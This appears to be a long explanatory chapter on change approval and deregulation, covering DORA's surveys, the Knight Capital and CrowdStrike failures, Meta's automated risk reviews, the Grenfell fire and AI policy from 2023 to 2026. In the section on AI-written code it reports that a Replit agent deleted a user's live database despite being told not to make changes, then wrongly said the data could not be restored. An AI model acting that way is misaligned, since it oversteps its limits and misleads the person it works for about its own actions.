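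Many large organizations also set up a change advisory board, a committee of managers and technical staff that approves, schedules or rejects proposed changes. Companies wanted the board to stop risky changes. It also helped them meet a common regulatory requirement, segregation of duties, under which someone other than the author has to approve each change. But many boards met once a week, and a large organization can have dozens or hundreds of changes a day, according to O'Reilly's handbook chapter *Optimizing change management (phase 3)*. Engineers had to wait for the next meeting, and their changes piled up into bigger releases.

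### Facebook changes its motto

In 2012 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company had a saying, "Move fast and break things", and that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. In April 2014 he replaced it with "Move fast with stable infrastructure" because, he said, stopping to fix bugs had been slowing the company down.

Facebook did not bring in approval boards, and by 2017 it was releasing changes to its website every few hours. A colleague read each change, and automated tests checked it. The new version went first to Facebook's own employees, then to 2% of its servers, and then to the rest if no alarms had gone off. Engineers call this a staged rollout or canary deployment. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the previous version.

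Small releases help mainly by making faults easier to find. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. A quarterly release of 50 changes then has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and engineers may have to check all 50 changes to find it. Releasing the changes one at a time still produces one fault on average, but engineers will know which change caused it. With a staged rollout, most users may never see the fault.

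A staged rollout catches only faults that show up quickly in something the engineers are measuring, and a rollback helps only if restoring the old version undoes the harm.

### The evidence against approval boards

The best-known evidence comes from yearly surveys of people who work in software, run from 2014 to 2017 by the researcher Nicole Forsgren and the software specialists Jez Humble and Gene Kim. They collected more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations. They also founded DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a company Google bought in 2018. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software and the people who run it act as one team.

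Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported in *Accelerate*, their 2018 book about these surveys, that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the change failure rate, the share of changes that go wrong and need fixing. They concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all" and recommended review by a colleague, backed by automated checks.

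DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* tested the question again with almost 1,000 respondents. People whose organization required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst-performing of four groups, and DORA again found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It found that extra approvals led teams to release larger batches less often, which was associated with more failures. People who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best group, which fits DeHart-Davis's theory that rules work better when people understand them.

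Outside approval has more evidence against it than most safeguards do. On these figures, it meets Bozeman's definition of red tape because it took effort and did not measurably serve its purpose.

The finding about failures is weaker than it looks. Respondents chose their failure rate from broad bands, and the lowest ran from 0% to 15%. A company whose board had cut failures from 10% of changes to 5% would have given the same answer. Companies also tend to add approvals after bad outages, as DORA points out, so those with the most trouble would be the most likely to have boards. Boards might therefore prevent some failures and still show no correlation with failure rates.

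The respondents rated both their own procedures and their own results, the same weakness Kelman found in red tape surveys. Forsgren and Kersten accept in *DevOps Metrics* that people can report these only in broad terms, and that their answers are suspect wherever honesty could get them punished. They recommend combining surveys with data from the software systems. DORA also found respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to invite others, so the sample probably leaned toward people who already knew about DevOps. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote a foreword to the book, warned that its conclusions matched much of what he had been advocating, and said he would trust them more once other teams had confirmed them by other methods. Derek Jones calls the book an "evangelistic reworking" of a more careful 2015 paper.

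For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later analysed company records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, and asked 23 firms for detailed figures. Only 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, so a typical firm would have been well inside DORA's best band. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, although firms usually sent them to a board. The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

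An approval board that never rejects a change may still do some good, because engineers may prepare more carefully if they expect questions. The higher failure rate of major changes isn't evidence against the boards, since those changes are riskier. The FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, as DORA had said. But firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year also did better, so the results don't support dropping controls in general. Firms that used DevOps more heavily had slightly more failures, though the FCA thought the sample was too small to draw a conclusion.

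Forrester, which sells advice to IT managers, describes a separate survey with a similar result in *The New Change Management*. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with failures or system availability, while effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. There is therefore a good case against making a distant committee approve every change, but it depends on colleagues and automated checks doing the committee's job.

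### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's order against the firm, traces the loss back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading feature called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
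2. In 2005 it moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, which told the feature when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated it.
4. From July 27 Knight copied the new code to its eight order-routing servers over several days. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
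5. On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
6. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more.
7. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, so Power Peg started running on those too.

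Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Outside investors had to rescue the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight had versions of the safeguards that modern companies rely on. It copied the code in stages, but the new program didn't start until August 1, so the earlier days couldn't show whether the code worked with real orders. It also tried a rollback, but the old version was the dangerous one. An approval board probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have approved the plan before the technician missed the server. The SEC said a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. That is close to the peer review DORA recommends, so the case doesn't contradict DORA's findings.

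Knight had never required a second check on this system, so it had not removed a safeguard to speed up. Other groups at the firm did have written procedures. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too.

### CrowdStrike

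CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks on a company's computers. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out what its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) calls a routine update. Computers that loaded it crashed, and crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected about 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported.

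CrowdStrike released new versions of its program gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent small data files describing new attack methods to all customers at once. It had good reason to do this, since attackers may use a new method within hours, and a data file probably seemed less dangerous than new code.

The faulty file belonged to a type with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values, a mismatch that The Hacker News (2024) called the most prominent of several failures. Earlier files of this type had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The July 19 file required the program to read that field, and when it tried to read the missing value, the whole machine crashed because the program ran in the core of Windows. CrowdStrike's automated checker had passed the file because it also expected 21 values.

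CrowdStrike said it had relied on the checker, a test in March and several earlier releases that had caused no trouble. But none of the earlier files had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that this one was safe.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then rollback was little use, because most of the broken computers crashed before they could download the correction, and technicians had to repair many by hand. About 99% were back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped the release there.

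CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollout for these files. It also made the program check that a value exists before reading it, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Knight had paid for most of its own mistake, but CrowdStrike's customers paid for much of this one. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million.

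### Meta's risk reviews

Some kinds of harm are harder to detect than crashes. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle government charges that it had misled users about their privacy. The settlement also required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch.

In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). According to OPB's republication of the NPR story, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. heise's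 *Internal documents* (2025) reports that Meta began phasing in the system that spring and saw automation as necessary to compete with TikTok, OpenAI and others.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that human experts would still handle complex ones. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said NPR had mischaracterized the plan and that AI was not making risk decisions at Meta, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk review organization and told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

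Removing some approval steps is sensible, because experts who review every small change to a button have less time for the dangerous changes. DORA makes the same argument against sending every software change through one process. But DORA's alternative depends on quick feedback. If a feature exposes teenagers to strangers or reveals someone's health information, no alert goes off and a rollback won't undo the harm, so the process has to catch the problem before launch.

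A privacy expert is most useful when the product team hasn't noticed a risk. If the same team fills in the questionnaire, it may leave that risk out, and the automated decision will miss it too. The team also wants to launch, a conflict of interest like that of the Boeing engineers who were certifying their own company's 737 MAX. Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no human has assessed. If experts reviewed a random sample of those projects without seeing the automated decisions, Meta could count the risks the questionnaire had missed.

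### When AI writes the code

Review by a colleague works only if the colleague has time to read the code. By 2025 programmers were using AI tools to write code much faster than anyone could review it. That year Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, published an analysis of more than 10,000 developers. On teams that used AI heavily, developers completed 98% more changes, but reviews took 91% longer and the average change was about two and a half times as large.

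DORA's 2024 survey found that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2% drop in release stability. DORA suspected that programmers were using AI to write bigger changes and losing the benefits of small ones. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. These surveys have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, but the Faros figures, which come from company records, also show changes getting bigger.

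In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit then separated test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. Unlike Lemkin's approval step, which was only an instruction to the agent, the separation of databases didn't depend on the agent's obedience.

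The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system two months earlier, disrupting a cost-tracking service in China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured permissions, not the AI, but it also began requiring peer review before anyone got access to live systems.

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI help. Amazon disputed parts of this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them, so the outages are poor evidence that AI writes worse code. But Amazon's response to the Kiro incident shows that a company used to releasing software quickly may still decide it needs another human check.

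Other companies are using AI for the review as well. When Anthropic launched an AI code reviewer in March 2026, it said each of its engineers was producing three times as much code as a year earlier. It also said the share of code changes receiving substantial review comments had risen from 16% to 54% since it began using the tool. These figures come from the company selling the tool, and more comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults. Anthropic still left the final approval to a person. An AI reviewer can read every line, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code if the two are similar.

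A company can keep peer review in its rules while its engineers approve thousand-line changes after a quick glance. Its records will show that a second person approved every change, which satisfies the requirement for segregation of duties, even if nobody found any errors. The new process must still catch the errors that the old step was there to catch, and a company can measure this by planting known faults in a sample of changes, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before release. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens to see whether the staff notice.

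## Britain's Red Tape Challenge and the Grenfell Tower fire

In 2011 the British government told its ministers to assume that a rule should go unless somebody could justify it, whereas most of the reformers in the earlier cases had to argue that a particular rule was out of date. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) documents unusually well how this affected the fire guidance for the outside walls of tall buildings. The public inquiry investigated the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017.

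The coalition government that took office in May 2010 believed that unnecessary regulation was holding back the economy. In April 2011 it launched the Red Tape Challenge, a website that listed existing regulations one sector at a time and asked the public which to scrap, simplify or keep. The launch notice, *Red Tape Challenge* (2011), gave ministers three months after each round to work out which rules should stay and why. The prime minister, David Cameron, wrote in his *Letter from the Prime Minister on cutting red tape* that ministers used to have to make the case for abolishing a rule, but now "we are changing the default setting".

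This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep a rule. As in the American reviews of banking rules, the people who paid for a rule also had more reason to write in than the people it protected. Cameron did say that some rules had to stay, and Local Government Lawyer's *Ministers choose retail sector for first "Red Tape Challenge"* quotes him telling ministers that the country needed proper standards "in areas like fire safety". His example of a silly rule was one about ice cream van jingles. By January 2014 the government had picked out more than 3,000 regulations to scrap or improve (*3000 regulations to be reformed or slashed*, 2014), and many of them may well have been useless.

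### One in, two out

A second policy required any department that introduced a rule adding to business costs from January 2011 to remove existing rules that cost business at least as much. The government's *One-in, One-out* calls the new rule an "IN" and the removed rule an "OUT". An independent committee checked the figures. In November 2012 ministers told Parliament that the policy had already cut the net cost to business by about £850 million (Hansard, 2012). From January 2013 departments had to save business twice what they added, and from March 2016 three times as much.

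The policy covered official guidance as well as law. Suppose, using invented figures, that a department rewrites its fire guidance and 10,000 firms each spend £100 of staff time reading it. That is a £1 million cost to business, so the department would have had to find £2 million of savings elsewhere in 2013, or £3 million in 2016. Any lives saved by preventing a fire would be left out of the calculation, which includes only costs and savings to business.

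Clearer guidance might also save firms time. James Wharton, a minister responsible for the building rules from 2015, thought clarifying the fire guidance would count as a reduction in regulation. But the officials who would have written it told the inquiry they had assumed even a simpler version would count as a cost.

### Guidance that an expert witness could not follow

England's Building Regulations require a building's outside walls to resist the spread of fire, and a government document called Approved Document B explains how to comply. For tall buildings, the document relied on a rating called Class 0, which describes how a product's surface behaves in a fire. A panel with polyethylene, a plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminum could get the rating even though the plastic burns fiercely.

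Another paragraph of the guidance said that insulation on buildings over 18 meters tall should be of limited combustibility. In 2006 officials added the word "filler" to it. Brian Martin, who was responsible for the guidance day to day from 2008, told the inquiry that the change was meant to rule out panels with combustible cores. The paragraph's heading still mentioned only insulation.

The problem with Class 0 was older than the Red Tape Challenge. In 1999 a committee of MPs recommended that cladding be either entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test, and said that reasonable precautions should not have to wait for a fire that killed many people. The department kept Class 0 and made the full-scale test an alternative to it. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which did fire research for the department, tested a wall with aluminum and polyethylene panels. The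 wall burned so badly that the inquiry calls the results startling, but nobody published them for many years.

In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed six people. Martin ended BRE's investigation for the department within four weeks, partly because the police and the fire brigade were running their own. BRE later tested the panels from under the windows for those investigations, and the panels burned so fiercely that BRE feared damage to its equipment. London's fire commissioner wanted the government to ask landlords across the country to check their buildings for similar panels. The department sent housing authorities a letter reminding them of the guidance.

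At the inquests in early 2013, the expert witness, a building surveyor, first said that the panels should have resisted fire for 30 minutes, then said that the requirement was 120 minutes, and the next day said that there was no such requirement. The coroner called the guidance "impenetrable". In March she wrote to Eric Pickles, the secretary of state responsible for building rules, recommending clear guidance on how to stop fire spreading over outside walls. She wanted it to be understandable to people throughout the building trade and to help those refurbishing older housing.

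### Four years without a refusal

In May 2013 officials advised Pickles that a full review of the fire guidance would use a lot of resources and disrupt the construction industry. They didn't offer him the option of revising only the part on outside walls, which the coroner had asked about. Martin, who wrote this section of the advice, accepted that he might have mentioned disruption to please a department committed to deregulation.

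Pickles replied to the coroner that he expected a new edition in 2016 or 2017. He believed that he had accepted her recommendation on outside walls. A year later Martin told another minister that the department had rejected it. Bob Ledsome, the senior official in charge of the building regulations, told the inquiry that it "was not absolutely accepted or absolutely rejected". The expected dates then kept changing:

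| When | What officials planned |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | A new edition of the fire guidance in 2016 or 2017 |
| March 2015 | Work on the review to continue throughout 2018 |
| September 2015 | A wider review of all the building rules, with simpler guidance by October 2017 and technical changes by October 2019 |
| April 2016 | Revised guidance by mid-2018 and revised regulations in 2019 |
| March 2017 | A discussion paper, still awaiting ministers' approval, on what the review should cover |

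The counting policy had its clearest effect in September 2015, when Ledsome and his colleague Richard Harral merged the fire guidance into the wider review. They did this because savings elsewhere in the package could offset the cost of any new fire requirements, which would make ministers more likely to approve it. The revision of one section then had to wait for a review of the whole system. Harral told the inquiry that officials felt they had no choice, because the government had designed the policy to make new regulation difficult, even where lives were at stake.

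The team also shrank, from 14 construction professionals in 2006 to five technical specialists in 2015. Until March 2015 it spent much of its time on the Housing Standards Review, the department's main project under the Red Tape Challenge. In January 2014 Cameron was promising to cut a hundred housebuilding rules to fewer than ten and save developers £60 million a year, according to Public Sector Executive's *‘Ridiculous’ regulations to be cut* (2014). The review explicitly excluded safety standards, but it took up the time of the people who were supposed to be revising them.

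Officials never told ministers that the delay might put lives at risk, but a group of MPs interested in fire safety warned them in at least 14 letters between March 2014 and April 2017. The MPs raised the use of Class 0 for outside walls and the growing use of combustible materials. In 2014 Martin drafted a reply for the minister, Stephen Williams, who told the group that he had neither seen nor heard anything to suggest changes were urgent. That November Martin wrote to a colleague that the department would change the guidance "when we're ready".

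### Who knew that the policy applied?

Pickles told the inquiry that applying the deregulation policy to the Building Regulations would have been "ludicrous". Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower week 71* reported that he relied on a letter of November 2011 in which his department asked for fire safety regulations to be left out. The exemption ministers granted the next year covered the Fire Safety Order, a separate law from the Building Regulations.

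Officials could blame the policy for their own inaction, and ministers could blame the officials, so both had reason to shade their evidence. The inquiry sided with the officials, mainly because the documents supported their account. Pickles had written to colleagues to clear changes to the building rules under the deregulation policy. In May 2013, the month he replied to the coroner, he also wrote to the Welsh government to criticize its law requiring sprinklers in new homes, saying that it added to the burden of regulation. Melanie Dawes, the department's top civil servant from 2015, said that the policy had "cast quite a shadow".

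The inquiry found that the policy had made officials less willing to give ministers candid advice about safety. The department accepted that officials had felt unable to propose new rules. But its lawyer denied that the department had held back its fire research because it was "enslaved to the deregulatory agenda", according to Construction Management's *Grenfell*.

No official asked for an exemption for the fire guidance, so nobody knows whether ministers would have refused. The government exempted rules affecting fire safety only after the Grenfell fire.

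### Deregulation and the other causes

Early on June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower reached the outside wall and spread across the building. A refurbishment that ended in mid-2016 had covered the concrete tower with aluminum and polyethylene panels.

The delays after 2013 can bear only limited blame, because even if the department had published its new edition on time, in 2016 or 2017, it would have come too late for a refurbishment that was finished by mid-2016. The May 2013 decision to fold the coroner's narrow request into a review lasting three or four years mattered more for Grenfell. The deregulation policy probably influenced that decision too, but so did Martin's belief that the guidance was already clear enough.

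The department also missed a simpler fix that the policy didn't prevent. In July 2014 cladding specialists met and discussed fires abroad involving panels like those later used at Grenfell. They agreed that the paragraph with the word "filler" was unclear, and someone suggested that the department publish a short clarification on its website. A BRE scientist offered to draft one but never did, and Martin, who had read the minutes, forgot about it. He, Harral and Ledsome all told the inquiry that the department could have published the clarification without much difficulty.

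The inquiry devoted a volume to the companies that sold and certified the materials, and found "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers, according to BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*. The inquiry concluded that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were, and that Celotex and Kingspan, which made insulation used on the tower, had misled buyers about how their products performed in fire tests. The British Board of Agrément, a private body, certified Arconic's panels without properly challenging the company. It was paid by the manufacturers whose products it assessed, a conflict of interest like that of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

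The inquiry said that the fire had no single cause, and it also criticized the architects, the builders and the organization that managed the tower. Clearer guidance wouldn't have made the manufacturers honest, but if it had plainly excluded panels with plastic cores from tall buildings, the designers could have ruled them out without relying on Arconic or its certificate.

### A new regulator

After the fire the government banned panels with ordinary polyethylene cores from the outside walls of buildings of any height. In 2022 Parliament passed the Building Safety Act, which created the Building Safety Regulator to approve work on tall residential buildings. The act also allows claims over problems up to 30 years old, according to the International Bar Association's *Grenfell report*.

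The government apologized for its part in the disaster in February 2025, in its response to the *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025). Its plans included a single regulator for the whole construction industry, according to Designing Buildings' *Reactions to the government response to the Grenfell inquiry final report*. A year later, the *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026) from the housing ministry (MHCLG) confirmed that the government had accepted all 58 recommendations. By September 2026 the government had completed 30 of 61 recommendations, but only 9 of the 28 on the construction industry, according to *Progress report September 2026* (2026). The total of 61 includes three left over from the inquiry's first report.

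In 2025 and 2026 housebuilders complained that the new regulator's approvals were holding up new homes. As with the FDA's drug reviews, whether this is red tape depends on how much of the delay is waiting and how much is checking. It would help to know how long applications wait before a reviewer starts work and how many designs the reviewers change because they find a danger.

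## Governments and AI: from safeguards to "barriers" and partly back, 2023 to 2026

The British ministers who launched the Red Tape Challenge were sorting through rules that had built up over decades. Governments had hardly any rules for advanced AI before 2023, so nobody could call the new ones left over from an earlier period. Even so, a new president revoked the first broad set in the United States less than 15 months after it was issued. In Bozeman's terms, rules that new had hardly had time to go bad, so their opponents had to argue that they were bad from the start or cost too much.

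President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Its strictest part applied to companies that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, which was more than any company had announced at the time. They had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it from theft and how it did in safety tests, but the order gave the government no power to stop a release.

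Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI, which directed officials to find and drop any agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way. The White House said Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Some of the criticism was fair. Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, and the amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. But companies had been reporting for only about a year, and the White House offered no assessment of whether the reports had been useful.

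Other governments changed their wording too, though the new words are a poor guide to what changed in practice.

| When | Who | New wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | United States | "Barriers" | Companies no longer had to report on their largest models |
| February 2025 | Britain | AI Safety Institute became AI Security Institute | It dropped bias and free speech and kept testing models |
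| June 2025 | United States | AI Safety Institute became Center for AI Standards and Innovation | It kept testing models by agreement with companies |
| July 2025 | United States | "Red tape" | The White House planned to ask businesses and the public which rules held AI back |
| November 2025 | European Union | "Simplification" | The Commission proposed delaying rules on high-risk AI |
| January 2026 | Pentagon | "Blockers" | A board gained power to waive requirements that are not in a statute |

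When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Yet later that year his department's testers found two security holes in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over its session, and OpenAI fixed them. The two institutes lost no legal power when they were renamed, because they had always relied on companies' consent.

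The July 2025 AI Action Plan was also less one-sided than its language suggested. Its first policy heading promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and it asked for examples much as the Red Tape Challenge had. But the plan called for government testing of advanced models for national security risks, and for research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

### Europe gives itself more time

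The EU had passed a binding law, the AI Act. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and school admissions, it requires companies to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were to start in August 2026, and a year later for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of a package to simplify digital laws. It did so because companies were supposed to show that they complied by following technical standards, and the standards bodies hadn't finished writing them. Without the standards, companies would have spent money guessing what the law required. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the package, which they saw as a rollback of people's rights.

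The Commission first wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than a set date. The European Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates, and in May 2026 they agreed on December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products. They kept the duties on general-purpose models, which companies can meet by following an EU code of practice.

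The unfinished standards are a better reason for delay than most in this history, because anyone could check whether the standards existed. Fixed dates are also harder to postpone quietly than the British fire guidance was. But until the duties start, people wrongly rejected by a hiring program have to rely on older laws about discrimination and personal data.

### The Pentagon's blockers

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, went furthest. On January 9, 2026, he sent military leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects, ranging from AI agents for office work to ones that help plan and carry out attacks.

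Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The blockers he listed included testing, certification and the authorization to operate, which is the security approval a system needs before it can run on a military network. The under secretary for research and engineering would set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

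He also shifted the burden of justification to offices that refuse data requests from the Pentagon's chief AI office. They now have seven days to explain a refusal to the same under secretary.

The chief AI office must report monthly on how fast the seven projects deploy their systems and rank other AI projects by speed and impact. It must also arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, which will be a main criterion in choosing suppliers. The FDA's deadlines, by comparison, left the agency free to refuse a drug. Hegseth asked for measures of use and effect on missions, but not of errors, accidents or skipped tests. A project leader who finds a fault and takes two months to fix it will therefore look worse on these measures than one who never checked for it.

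Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", a phrase he didn't define. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what its makers and users intend, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean that the offices involved agree. On either reading, the claim can't hold for every system the strategy covers. Badly drafted routine emails waste a few minutes, but a program that misreads an image of a target can get the wrong people killed.

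Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that barriers such as testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in an official news story, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This classed testing as an operational risk, although its purpose is to find such risks.

The under secretary who runs the waiver board also receives the monthly speed reports. The chief AI office has reported to the under secretary since August 2025, and the under secretary's staff oversee weapons testing during development. Marshall's safety office had a similar conflict of interest before the Challenger accident.

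Limiting the board to requirements outside statute is a safeguard for the largest weapons programs, since Congress has required operational tests for them by law. But the Pentagon's main rules on AI are in its own memos and directives, so the limit doesn't protect them. Whether Congress wrote a rule also doesn't show whether the rule works.

### The case for hurrying

The Pentagon really is slow. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 79 major weapons programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver anything usable, up from 10 years in 2019. A commercial AI model can be out of date within months, so a year-long approval process means soldiers get an old model, which may also be less reliable than its successor.

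Officials also pointed to China's military buildup. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the under secretary, Emil Michael, as saying that the department had never used AI to its full potential. Soldiers who die in a war for lack of a better system are as hard to identify as patients who died waiting for a drug.

Part of Hegseth's strategy removes real red tape. He wanted offices to accept security approvals that other offices had already given. A second check of the same software against the same standard adds little. The strategy would have been easier to defend if it had distinguished duplicate checks from cases where a system is tested only once.

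### Discretion without the people to use it

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary on procurement law, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into something officials can negotiate away. It also points out that Hegseth made "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying AI without giving contracting officers a method for judging it. Its best argument is that deciding when to waive a fixed rule takes more judgment than following it, and that the Pentagon was losing the people with that judgment through retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

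The strategy doesn't order the board to waive any specific requirement, so the argument is about risk. To see how the board uses its power, outsiders would need a list of its waivers, with the reason for each and what happened afterwards, but Hegseth didn't require the board to publish one.

The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2022 it set out 64 pieces of work to put them into practice, on the theory that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" to mean truthful systems that the military used securely and legally. He also wanted models free of any supplier's limits on lawful military use.

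The older approach was still official policy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes the office responsible for it as still at work but short of staff, and recommends that the chief AI office fix the staffing problem. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. By then the Pentagon was reporting 378 uses of AI. This is decoupling, in which an organization keeps its formal policy while its practice moves away from it.

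The Department of Homeland Security has given a single official an even broader waiver power. Its September 2026 AI policy still prohibits improper large-scale surveillance, but *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Bowman said that waivers need no independent review and have no expiration date. They must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects any competent official to find a justification.

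Waivers can be useful, since nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. They can also go wrong, as NASA's six waivers for the Shuttle's booster joint did, even though each applied to only one flight.

### Cutting the testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that didn't work. The armed forces run most of their own tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programs and tells Congress whether the weapons worked in realistic conditions.

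In May 2025, eight months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. His reason was that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended the office's contractor support and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

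*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports former officials' differing views of the cut. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, described the appeal to contractors as "No testers, no failures". William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under Biden, said program managers and manufacturers might not admit that a test had been inadequate. But Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thought the office had expanded over the years and was burdensome, and that scaling it back "might make some sense".

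A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per authorized civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

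By these figures, the workload per post nearly tripled, although the office had shortened its list of programs by a third. The true increase was smaller, because only 82 civilians were working there before the cut, or about one for every 3.2 programs. But the figures leave out the contractors. The office also lost access to its central store of test data for about two months, because a contractor had been managing it.

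GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". If a weapon isn't tested, its crew may first learn about a fault in combat.

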